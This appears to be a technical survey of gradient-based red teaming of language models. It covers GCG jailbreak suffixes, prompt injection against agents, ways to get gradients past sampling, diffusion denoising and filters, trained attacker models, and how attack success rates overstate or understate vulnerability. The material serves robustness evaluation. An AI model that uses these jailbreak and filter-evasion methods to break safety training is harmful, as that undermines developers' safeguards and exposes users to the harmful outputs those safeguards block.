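# Gradient-based red teaming of AI systems that are hard to differentiate

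## How gradient-based attacks work and what their failure can mean

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses. AI developers use it to test language models before release, using both human testers and programs that automatically search for harmful inputs. Many of these programs are gradient-based. They use the model's inner workings to calculate which small change to an input would most raise the chance of a failure, make a change of that kind, and repeat.

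A directed search can find failures that random testing would almost never hit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, where a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the flaw. But the search needs a gradient, which exists only where a computation is differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its input. Many current AI systems include steps that are not differentiable. Some choose words at random, some fill in a masked text over several steps, and some work as agents, which are language models that run in a loop, calling tools and reading the results until a task is done. Gradient-based attacks often score poorly on such systems, which could mean either that the system is safe or that the attack is a bad test of it.

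### Tokens, loss and gradient

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability that the model would write a particular sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated from everything before it.

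A loss is a number that measures how far a model's output is from some target. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that make up the model. An attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input. Both get the direction of adjustment from the gradient, which lists how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each adjustable number changed slightly. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the network.

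With images, an attacker can change every pixel slightly in the direction that helps the attack. Text tokens can't be changed slightly, because each token must be one vocabulary entry or another.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard way to use gradients on text. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* to make chat models comply with harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. The attacker appends a suffix to the harmful request, 20 tokens long in the original experiments. GCG then changes only the suffix, one token at a time.

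The search needs something to aim at. Aiming for a complete harmful answer would tie the attack to one exact wording out of many that would do. Aiming only for a first word such as "Sure" is too loose, because a suffix that made the model drop the request and tell a joke would also score well. Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative target, an opening phrase in which the model agrees to the request and restates it. They found that a model which has begun this way tends to carry on with the harmful content. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of that opening:

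L(x) = −log p(y | x)

Here x is the whole input, including the suffix, and y is the affirmative phrase. The loss is zero if the model is certain to open with y, and it rises as y becomes less likely. This loss is a surrogate objective, meaning an easily optimized substitute for the harm the attacker cares about. It is an imperfect substitute because a model may open with y and then provide nothing useful, or may comply fully without producing y.

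To get a gradient out of discrete text, GCG writes each token as a one-hot vector: a list as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The arithmetic inside the model would work just as well with fractions in the list, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry. If g is the list of slopes at one position in the suffix, then replacing token a with token b changes the loss by roughly

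ΔL ≈ g[b] − g[a]

The estimate is crude because the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to make a shortlist. At each of the 20 positions, it keeps the 256 tokens with the largest estimated drop in loss, which leaves about 5,000 possible swaps out of 640,000 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It draws 512 of these swaps at random, runs the model on each resulting suffix and computes the true loss. It then greedily adopts the candidate with the lowest loss, computes a new gradient and repeats. The original runs lasted 500 steps, so each tested 256,000 candidates to produce a single suffix.

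Small changes to this loop can greatly affect how often the attack succeeds. An older method, AutoPrompt, uses the same gradient but picks one position at each step before trying any swaps, and tries them only there. Zou and colleagues tested both methods, with the same batch size, on making Vicuna-7B, an open model, output exact harmful strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings and GCG on 88%. Two other gradient-based methods, GBDA and PEZ, succeeded on none. When any compliant answer to a harmful request counted as success, GCG succeeded on 99% of requests with Vicuna-7B and 56% with Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. A single suffix optimized on 25 requests at once worked better on the Llama model, succeeding on 84% of requests that were not used in the search.

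### Access, threat models and adaptive attacks

GCG is a white-box attack, which means the attacker has access to the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) further divides black-box access by whether the attacker sees the model's probabilities or only the finished text.

A black-box attacker can still run GCG on an open model and try the resulting suffix on a closed one, which is called transfer. In 2023, Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes per request and succeeded on 86.6% of requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% to GPT-4 and 2.1% to Claude 2. Past a certain point in the optimization, the loss on the open models kept falling slowly while the success rate on other models declined, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too specialized.

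Access is one part of a threat model, which Carlini and colleagues describe as a set of assumptions about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) define a threat model for agents in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. Their attacker wants the agent to take a particular unauthorized action, such as sending an email. The attacker cannot change the user's instructions but can plant text where the agent will read it, such as in a calendar entry or on a web page. This is called indirect prompt injection. The attacker knows how the agent's prompts and tools work, and may or may not know what task the user will set. After each run, a program checks the mailbox, bank account or files to see whether the agent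 took the action.

Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how a defence works, a rule named after the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs. Evaluators therefore need adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned against the particular system under test. Carlini and colleagues consider a published attack with its default settings insufficient, because its inventors could only have tuned those settings on older defences.

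### What an attack success rate counts

Evaluators usually summarize a test with an attack success rate, or ASR. The name is a little misleading. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that the rate is normally the share of goals the attacker met, not the share of individual attacks that worked. A goal is something like one harmful request. For each request, a judge decides whether a response counts as a success. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model.

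The number of tries per request has a large effect on the measured success rate. If a single attempt works with probability p and attempts are independent, at least one of N attempts works with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give an example in which p is 1% and the chance of at least one success after 90 attempts is about 60%, even though each attempt is no more likely to work. When N counts complete, independent runs of an attack, the share of test cases with at least one success is called the success at N. People do confuse rates based on one try with rates based on many. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison on a Llama 2 model in which GCG scored 31% using one response per request, while a rival method scored 89% using the best of 392.

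The measured success rate can depend just as much on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues ran GCG on Qwen3-8B, an open model, with 50 harmful requests and 250 steps for each suffix. The success rate was 74% with keyword matching, which counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 24% with a classifier trained on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 28% with a larger language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were.

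### The evaluation gap

A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, because the harmful output can be inspected. If an attack fails, a different attack or a larger attack budget (the compute, queries, time and human effort allowed) might still succeed, so a measured success rate is only a lower bound on the system's vulnerability. Nasr and colleagues say that an empirical evaluation can never prove a defence robust and can only fail to prove it broken. Their adaptive attacks got past most of 12 published defences more than 90% of the time.

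Suppose that an attack on some system reaches 5%. A month later another team, under the same threat model, reaches 60%. The system has not changed. Its vulnerability was at least 60% all along, and the first test missed at least 55 percentage points of it. The evaluation gap is the difference between the success rate that the tested attacks reached, R, and the highest rate that any attacker within the threat model could reach, R*:

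evaluation gap = R* − R

Nobody can try every possible attacker, so R* is unknown. A better attack reveals part of the gap, but failing to find one does not show that the gap is zero. In the 2023 experiments on Vicuna-7B, an evaluator who ran only PEZ would have recorded a 0% success rate on the exact strings. AutoPrompt would have raised that to 25%, and GCG to 88%.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) had already defined a similar quantity for image classifiers, called obscurity. Obscurity is the true worst-case risk minus the risk that a given attack measures. One defence in the study had 75% accuracy under the original test and 0% under a stronger one. Gradients can also mislead an attacker, so that following them does not lead to harmful inputs even though such inputs exist. Researchers call this obfuscated gradients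 or gradient masking.

The lower bound holds only if the recorded successes are real. If a judge catches 90% of true successes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless answers, a true success rate of 5% would be measured as 14% on average. The error can be far larger in practice. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong scored 96.0% by keyword matching but 2.7% with the language-model judge. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna that the team checked, 31 merely translated the request back into English. With a small sample, the measured rate can also exceed the true one by chance.

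How much a failed attack should reassure evaluators depends on how likely the same attack was to succeed against an unsafe system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a ratio, (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀), where q₁ is the attack's chance of success if the system is unsafe and q₀ is its chance if the system is acceptably safe. Multiplying the prior odds that the system is unsafe by this ratio gives the odds after a failed attack. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failure divides the odds by nine. If both are 0.9, a failure leaves the odds unchanged, however often the attack has succeeded before. If the attack would succeed against an unsafe system only 5% of the time, and never against a safe one, a failure reduces the odds by only a twentieth. Evaluators who use weak attacks are in this last situation, often without knowing it.

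Other methods also give information about the unknown R*. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no input of a specified kind will cause a failure, so it gives a lower bound on robustness, while an attack gives an upper bound. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses both, but its certificates do not cover a whole deployed system, or attacks that insert and delete text. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) describes how evaluators can alter a model's weights or internal activity to look for signs of failures that a search over inputs missed. Its experiments used only variants of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

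### GCG on the models of 2025 and 2026

GCG's 2023 results are out of date, and its success rates on newer models are mostly lower. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the judge and measured success rates of 62.6% on a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters, 39.9% on a Llama 3.2 model with one billion and 4.0% on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that the search gets stuck in larger models because their loss landscapes are more complicated. That may be right, but the three models also differ in developer and training, not only in size. Each run also had a small search budget of 200 steps with 100 candidates per step, about a thirteenth as many suffixes as the original GCG tried.

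Changes in measurement account for some of the apparent decline. When Nguyen and colleagues retested GCG on Vicuna-7B in 2026, it still scored 90% by keyword matching but only 34% with the language-model judge. Bugs may also contribute. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a shared toolbox for such tests, reports that implementations often contain bugs.

Hofer and colleagues tested two attack methods on AI agents: GCG and TAP, a black-box method in which one language model writes and refines attacks while another scores them. Against the same Qwen3-4B agent, GCG had a success rate of 24.1% and TAP 45.2%, so testing with GCG alone would have made the agent look much safer than it was. The researchers attribute GCG's lower rate to unstable optimization at reasonable compute budgets. Attacks they developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based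 attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

A failed gradient-based attack can mean three things. The system may be robust, with few or no harmful inputs for any attacker within the threat model to find. The attack may have missed harmful inputs because it was too weak, badly aimed or badly built. Or the test may have measured only how hard the system is to attack, and someone willing to spend more compute, queries or effort would succeed.

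## Where the gradient is lost and what can replace it

GCG gets an exact gradient from backpropagation because the attacker supplies the words of the target phrase, so the model only computes their probabilities, without generating any tokens. But to find out whether an input causes harm, the attacker has to run the system, which picks tokens, calls software and passes its output through filters. Most of these steps have no useful derivative.

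### The attacker's true objective

Let x be the input and y everything the system produces in response, including text, tool calls and their effects. Let h(y) be a score for how harmful y is, between 0 and 1. The same x can lead to many different outputs, so a natural goal for the attacker is to maximize the average harm:

J(x) = E[h(y)] = Σ P(y | x) h(y)

J(x) is the sum of h(y) over every possible output y, weighted by the probability that the model produces y from the prompt x. If h(y) is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for all others, J(x) is the probability of harm. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) defines attacks in terms of this quantity, and *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) calls it the expected harm of a prompt.

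J(x) has a gradient if the software samples from the model's full probabilities. Each P(y | x) is a product of token probabilities that change smoothly with the one-hot entries of the input, so J(x), which is a weighted sum of these products, changes smoothly too. But the sum has too many terms to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^450 possible responses of 100 tokens. An attacker can only estimate J(x) from a sample of outputs, and backpropagation can't pass through the sampling step.

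Many evaluators turn off random sampling and have the model always choose the most probable token, which makes the objective worse for a gradient method. Each x then produces only one output, so J(x) stays flat until a change in x alters which token is chosen, and then it jumps. Random sampling gives the attacker a smoother objective.

GCG avoids the sum by replacing it with one hand-picked output. Geisler and colleagues show that GCG's affirmative target is a special case of J(x) in which the reward is 1 for the agreeable opening phrase and the "sampler" always draws that phrase. They call it a biased estimator of the true objective.

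### Where differentiation stops

Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 0.41 and another 0.39, and the software picks the first and passes only that token to the next step. If a small change in the input moves the probabilities to 0.411 and 0.389, the software still picks the same token, so the derivative of the choice is zero. At an exact tie, the derivative is undefined. A 200-token answer contains 200 such choices, and each affects all the later ones.

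Diffusion language models make their choices in a different order. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained one called LLaDA with 8 billion parameters. For each training text y₀, they drew a number t between 0 and 1 and replaced each token with a mask symbol with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0 the text is intact, and at t = 1 it is all masks. The network sees the partly masked text yₜ and predicts all the missing tokens at once. Its loss is

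ℓ(y₀) = E[(1/t) Σ −log p(y₀ⁱ | yₜ)]

where the sum covers the masked positions i and the average is over t and the random masks. The factor 1/t makes up for the fact that a small t leaves few tokens to predict.

To write a reply, the software starts with the prompt followed by only masks and lowers t from 1 to 0 in steps. At each step from t to a smaller value s, the network predicts every masked token. The software then masks a fraction s/t of these predictions again, on average, and keeps the rest. With four equal steps, the masked share of the reply falls from 100% to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%. In principle the software picks the positions to mask again at random, but Nie and colleagues also describe a version that keeps the predictions with the highest probability. Each step then requires discrete choices of both tokens and positions, and later predictions depend on what the software has kept.

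GCG's shortcut also doesn't work for diffusion models. In a left-to-right model, the probability of a fixed phrase is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities. A diffusion model can fill in the same tokens in many different orders, and Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) call the exact probability intractable in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*. The loss ℓ gives only an upper bound on the negative log-probability, and it has to be estimated from random draws of t and the masks. Nie and colleagues needed over 1,000 draws for a stable estimate with the formula above, but only 128 with a variant that masks an exact number of tokens.

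An agent does harm by acting, and to act it usually has to write a tool call in a strict format. One misplaced bracket can stop the call from running. A call that does run is executed by outside software, such as a mail server, which provides no gradient. The result comes back as text, the agent writes its next call, and the files or accounts it is working with may have changed in the meantime. Hofer and colleagues aimed GCG at a sentence in which the agent announces what it will do. In their tests, this worked better than targeting the tool call itself, which took many tokens and broke easily.

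Deployed systems often have separate filters that check prompts and responses and replace anything suspicious with a fixed refusal. Such a filter may compute a smooth score internally, but an attacker who sees only "blocked" or "not blocked" is observing a step function, and can't tell a prompt that almost got past the filter from one that wasn't close.

The search optimizes a sequence of tokens, but the attacker delivers a string of characters, which the system may split into different tokens. The model then receives an input that the search never tested. Hofer and colleagues converted each candidate to text and back to tokens, and discarded any that changed. They also used only printable characters, so that the attack would survive the data formats that tools use.

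### Four ways a gradient can fail

The gradient can be **zero or undefined**, as when the system makes a discrete choice of token or uses a parser or a yes/no filter. It can be **noisy**, which means it is correct on average but any one sample is mostly random error. It can **explode or vanish** over a long chain of steps. The attacker may also have an exact gradient **of the wrong quantity**. An evaluator sees the same low success rate in all four cases, but each needs a different fix.

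Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain the exploding and vanishing kind. If the state of a system after each step depends on the state before it, the chain rule gives the effect of the first state on the last as a product:

∂s_N/∂s₀ = A_N × … × A₂ × A₁

Each A is a Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that describes how a small change in the state before one step alters the state after it. If every step multiplies a small change by 1.2, then 50 steps multiply it by about 9,100. If the factor is 0.8, then 50 steps shrink the change to about 0.000014 of its original size.

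Metz and colleagues tried to train the controller of a simulated robot called Ant by backpropagating through 400 steps of a physics simulation, but found no useful controller despite an extensive search over settings. Cutting the gradient off after a fixed number of steps worked only for a narrow range of cut-off lengths. With short cut-offs, the robot typically learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet, because the gradient left out long-term effects. Limiting the size of the gradient (clipping) didn't help at any setting they tried. A possible reason, given in *PIPPS* (2019), is that the variance of the gradient explodes along with its size, so its direction becomes close to random and clipping only shortens a random step.

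Those experiments used robots, molecules and small neural networks, so they are indirect evidence about language agents. In an ordinary agent, discrete choices stop backpropagation long before gradients can explode. Gradients would explode if an attacker replaced those choices with smooth ones and then backpropagated through the whole loop. Memory is also an obstacle. Metz and colleagues note that backpropagating through N steps takes about N times the memory of a forward pass, or √N times with a method that recomputes intermediate results.

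A gradient of the wrong quantity is harder to notice, because the loss still falls even when the harm doesn't rise. This can happen when an attack optimizes for an opening phrase, as GCG does, or for the sentence in which an agent announces an action. Geisler and colleagues point out that with such an objective even an all-powerful optimizer might produce a failed attack. The diffusion loss has a similar weakness because it is only a bound, which an attacker can lower without making the target phrase any more likely. *GDSD* (2026), on training diffusion models by trial and error, reports that using the bound in place of the true probability introduces a bias that can make training collapse. Drawing more samples reduces noise but doesn't remove this bias.

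GCG has a mild form of the same fault because it only roughly estimates the effect of swapping a token. *ADAPT* (2026) tested this estimate in a GCG-style search for prompts that activate a chosen feature inside a language model. Among the tokens on GCG's shortlist, those with the best gradients were hardly more likely to actually improve the result than those ranked far below them. The experiment didn't involve attacks, and the shortlist as a whole may still be better than the rest of the vocabulary.

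GCG can work with a poor gradient because it computes the true loss of each candidate before adopting one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) takes advantage of this by replacing GCG's backward pass with a learned prediction of the gradient. But this safeguard requires an exact loss. If the loss is estimated from a few random samples, picking the best of 512 candidates largely means picking the one with the most favorable sampling error. If all 512 were equally good and the errors were normally distributed, the winner's estimated loss would on average be about three standard errors below its true loss.

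### Putting a smooth step in place of a hard one

A gradient estimator is a method that approximates a gradient where the exact one is undefined, zero or too costly. The simplest is the straight-through estimator, which makes the hard choice when running the system and pretends it was a smooth one when computing the gradient. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* (2024) writes it in a form equivalent to

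z = soft + SG(hard − soft)

Here "hard" is the one-hot vector of the chosen token, "soft" is a smooth vector that approximates it, and SG stands for stop-gradient, which keeps the value in the brackets but treats it as a constant when differentiating. In the forward pass, the two soft terms cancel, so z equals the hard choice. In the backward pass, only the first soft term contributes to the gradient.

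This takes no more computation than ordinary backpropagation, but the result is biased because the slope belongs to a computation that the system didn't perform. Averaging over more samples doesn't remove this bias. The same trick works on other components. If a system rounds its inputs, an attacker can round them in the forward pass and ignore the rounding in the backward pass. For a yes/no filter, the attacker can train a small smooth classifier to imitate the filter's decisions and differentiate that classifier instead. This method, called backward-pass approximation, works only as well as the stand-in's slopes match the real component's behaviour.

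For random choices, Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known way of drawing a token. If the model gives token i the probability πᵢ, add a random number gᵢ from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to log πᵢ and take the token with the largest total. Each token then comes out with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is now in the numbers gᵢ, which don't depend on the input, so the only obstacle left is taking the largest. Jang and colleagues replace that step with a smooth version:

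zᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

The lower the temperature τ, the closer the result is to a hard choice of one token. For example, if two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and the random numbers are 0.2 and 0.5, the result at τ = 0.1 is about (0.996, 0.004), almost a hard choice of the first token. At τ = 1 it is (0.63, 0.37), and at τ = 10 it is (0.51, 0.49), nearly an even split.

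A high temperature therefore gives a smooth gradient for a mixture of tokens that the real system would never produce. A low temperature reduces this bias but raises the gradient's variance. With two tokens, the slope of z₁ with respect to the gap between the two totals is z₁(1 − z₁)/τ. At τ = 0.1 this slope is close to zero for most draws but reaches 2.5 when the tokens are nearly tied, so a few draws dominate the average. Jang and colleagues start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually.

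In its developers' own tests, Gumbel-softmax outperformed the score-function estimator described below. When predicting the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, it reached a loss of 59.0, compared with 59.7 for its straight-through version and 73.1 for the score-function estimator (lower is better). The network made 40 random choices among 10 options each, whereas a language model's answer involves hundreds of choices among tens of thousands of options, with each choice depending on the earlier ones.

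Researchers have applied both methods to denoising, but to steer or train models rather than attack them. *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models via Importance Weighting* (2025) uses Gumbel-softmax to get a gradient through the random draw in a denoising step, and notes that the reward must be differentiable too. A program that checks whether an email was sent is not. *Plug-and-Play Guidance for Discrete Diffusion Models via Gradient-Informed Logit Correction* (2026) combines Gumbel-softmax with straight-through, but reports that differentiating back to the network's discrete input adds so much noise that the signal doesn't build up coherently from step to step.

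### Averaging over randomness

If the path from input to score is smooth but has random elements ε in it, an attacker can run the system n times and average the gradients:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ ∇h(f(x, εᵢ))

where f(x, ε) is the output for input x and random draw ε. Attackers use this on image classifiers that shift or resize each picture at random. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, at the cost of n forward and backward passes. It can't help where the path contains a hard choice, because the average of any number of zeros is zero.

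How many samples does it take? Suppose the true gradient has length 1, and the noise in a single sample has length 10 and points in an unrelated direction. Averaging n independent samples shrinks the noise to 10/√n. In a space with many dimensions, the noise is almost perpendicular to the true gradient, so by Pythagoras the estimate has length √(1 + 100/n). The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for perfect alignment and 0 for none, is then about

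1 / √(1 + 100/n)

With one sample the alignment is about 0.10, and with 100 samples it is 0.71. Reaching 0.95 takes about 930.

GCG's gradient has 640,000 entries for a 20-token suffix. A random direction in a space that large would typically have an alignment of only about 0.001, so an alignment of 0.10 still provides useful information. A method that takes many tiny steps can make progress with a gradient at that alignment, because the errors partly cancel across steps. GCG has much less opportunity to average out its errors, because it replaces a whole token at every step and then computes a fresh gradient.

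For diffusion models, it also matters which kind of randomness the attacker averages over. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) splits the variance of the estimated bound into two parts:

variance = V_time/n_time + V_mask/(n_time × n_mask)

Here n_time is the number of values of t drawn and n_mask is the number of random masks tried per value. The gradient with respect to the model's weights follows the same pattern. If an attacker can run 16 evaluations, using 16 masks at a single value of t does not reduce V_time, while using one mask at each of 16 values divides both parts by 16.

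Rojas and colleagues found that V_time is the larger part and that the loss changes with t along a smooth, predictable curve. They therefore evaluated the loss at a few fixed points instead of random ones, and got most of the benefit from only two or three. They did this to train diffusion models, but an attacker could use the same method. The attack in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) instead estimates each gradient from one random t and one mask, because backpropagating through every denoising step would take too much memory.

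### The score-function estimator

An attacker can also leave the hard steps alone and differentiate the probabilities instead. Because ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient of expected harm becomes

∇J(x) = Σ h(y) ∇P(y | x) = E[h(y) ∇log P(y | x)]

To use the score-function estimator, also known as REINFORCE, the attacker samples some responses, has a judge score each one, computes the direction that would make each response more likely, and averages those directions, weighted by the scores. The score h(y) only has to be a number, so it can come from a person, a parser or a program that inspects a mailbox.

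*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) gives the mild conditions under which the estimate is unbiased. The main one is that the probabilities must change smoothly with x, which rules out a system that always takes the most probable token. The attacker still needs white-box access to the model to compute ∇log P. Each sample requires a full run of the system, a judgment and a backward pass.

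The drawback is high variance. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the score, giving (h(y) − b) ∇log P(y | x). This leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged, because the probabilities sum to 1 and the average of ∇log P is therefore zero. For each response, Geisler and colleagues use the mean score of the other sampled responses as the baseline. If four responses score 0, 0, 0 and 1, the harmful one gets a weight of 1 and the harmless ones get −1/3 each. The search then moves towards the harmful response and away from the others.

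Geisler and colleagues' attack raised GCG's success rate against several safety-trained models. It uses at most four responses per step: a fixed example of the kind of answer wanted, the model's most probable answer, a randomly drawn response, and the most likely harmful response found so far, if there is one. Using so few responses, and drawing only one at random, saves computation but gives up some of the theoretical guarantee. If all the responses are harmless, the weights would all be zero, so Geisler and colleagues add a small constant to the baseline. This pushes the search away from its current responses but gives it no information about where to go.

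The estimator suits agents well in principle. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* writes the probability of a whole run in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as a product of the probabilities of the decision-maker's choices and the environment's reactions. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the quantity being adjusted. An attacker can treat an agent the same way, without differentiating the mail server. But if the outside software reacts to the attacker's wording, as a search engine does when it ranks pages, its terms belong in the gradient, and leaving them out biases the estimate.

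Diffusion models are again difficult because log P(y | x) is intractable. One shortcut estimates it in a single pass by predicting the whole reply from a fully masked one. Rojas and colleagues call this severely biased because it ignores how the tokens of a reply depend on each other. They instead use the bound ℓ, which is more accurate but takes several evaluations. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) derives a score-function method for discrete diffusion that can handle non-differentiable rewards.

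Even when backpropagation is possible, estimating the gradient from the function's values alone can be less noisy. Metz and colleagues compared the two methods on a simple curve with ripples in it. As the ripples got tighter, the variance of the backpropagated gradient kept growing, while that of the value-based estimate stayed constant.

### Finite differences and random search

With access only to outputs, an attacker can still estimate a slope by changing one number in the input slightly in each direction and comparing the results:

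∂J/∂xᵢ ≈ [J(x + δeᵢ) − J(x − δeᵢ)] / 2δ

Here eᵢ picks out the i-th number and δ is the size of the change. A smaller δ reduces the bias, but if J is itself an estimate, dividing by a small δ magnifies its noise. Computing the full gradient takes two evaluations of J for every number in the input.

Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so the closest equivalent is to swap one token and measure the effect. Suppose one of the 640,000 possible swaps in a 20-token suffix would raise the chance of a harmful response from 1% to 2%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, an attacker would need about 1,200 responses to each prompt. Testing every swap this precisely would take more than 700 million responses for a single step.

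A cheaper variant, called evolution strategies, shifts all the numbers at once in random directions u and averages the directions according to how well each one did:

ĝ = (1/nσ) Σ J(x + σuᵢ) uᵢ

This estimates the gradient of a blurred version of J, where σ sets the amount of blur. A larger σ lowers the variance but hides more detail. Metz and colleagues recommend trying such methods when backpropagated gradients explode, though these methods work less well as the number of dimensions grows. An attacker who can send only text can't add small random numbers to the text, but can add them to the weights of a second model that writes the attacks.

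In random search, the attacker makes a random change to the prompt, keeps it if the score improves, and tries again. The method uses no gradient, so gradient bias isn't a problem, and it works on anything that returns a score, but it may need a great many queries. GCG is already partly a random search, and a purely random version omits its gradient-based shortlist. Both versions need scores that vary, because the attacker can't tell a better prompt from a worse one if every attempt scores zero.

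### Training a model to attack

The last substitute moves the gradient out of the target altogether. The attacker trains a language model, A, to write attacks and applies the score-function estimator to that model's own weights φ:

gradient = E[h(y) ∇log A(x)]

Here A(x) is the probability that the attacking model writes x, and the gradient is with respect to φ. The target can be any system that accepts an input and returns something to score. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. Unlike tokens, weights can change by tiny amounts, so training can average the noise over many steps and requests. Training takes a lot of compute, but the finished attacker can write new attacks with little.

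*All you need to break LLMs* takes this approach, with one change. After each round, it pairs high-scoring prompts with low-scoring ones and trains the attacking model to prefer the high-scoring prompts. It can train on each pair several times, so it needs fewer queries to the target.

All these methods need some successes to learn from. If an attack works 1% of the time, the chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so an attacker needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At a success rate of 0.01%, the attacker needs about 30,000. Until the first success, a reward that counts only successes is always zero and gives no signal.

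By the same arithmetic, an evaluator who sees 299 failures in a row can conclude with 95% confidence that this attack succeeds at most 1% of the time. But the evaluator cannot tell from those failures how often the attack would have succeeded after learning from its first success.

Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out how this affects training on agents. Their method writes K attacks for each test case and compares their rewards, so it learns only if some succeed and some fail. If each attack succeeds with probability s, the chance of that is

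1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With s = 1% and K = 10, about 9.6% of groups are useful. With s = 0.01%, only 0.1% are.

One option is a score that gives credit for partial progress. In Hofer and colleagues' black-box attack, a language model rates the agent's response from 1 to 10, which can reward progress that a simple check of the mailbox would miss. This risks optimizing the wrong quantity again, since an agent may sound willing without ever acting.

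Yin and colleagues kept the yes/no reward but trained the attacking model on an easier target first, then on harder ones. Before moving to each harder target, they made sure the attacker already had some success against it. The attacker never succeeded when they trained it directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, but when they trained it on two easier targets first, at least one of ten attacks worked in 45.0% of test cases.

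## The view that the system is really harder to attack

A gradient-based attack may fail because few successful attacks exist. On this view, the measured success rate R is low because the highest possible rate, R*, is also low, and whatever makes the gradients hard to use also protects the system.

Once GCG has pushed a left-to-right model into an agreeable opening phrase, the model can't revise that phrase, and every later token depends on it. A process that revises its work has more chances to recover. A diffusion language model may fill in "Sure" as the first word of a reply, mask it again, and replace it with "Sorry" after generating more of the answer. An agent that makes a new plan after each tool result may detect a problem before it sends an email. Random sampling also makes the attack harder, because the input has to raise the probability of harm across the whole range of possible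 responses rather than make just one of them harmful.

Some research on diffusion models supports this view. *Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) argues that the middle of a reply matters more for safety than its opening, and that attackers have little power over the middle. *DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found that LLaDA became safer when the software chose at random which predicted tokens to keep, instead of keeping the most probable ones, but the text got worse.

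If the system is really harder to attack, attacks that use no gradient should also do badly against it. They should do well if the gradient-based attack failed only because its gradient was bad.

### GCG and black-box attacks on diffusion models

To test this prediction, *A Fragile Guardrail* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) first ran GCG against LLaDA-1.5, a version of LLaDA trained further on preferences. It used the 100 harmful requests from the benchmark *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024). GCG succeeded on 16% of the requests, according to a language-model judge. *AttnGCG* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024) had reported a GCG success rate of 50% against Llama-3-8B, a left-to-right model of about the same size. With some prompts, LLaDA-1.5 produced agreeable words such as "Sure" in the early denoising steps but switched to a refusal by the end.

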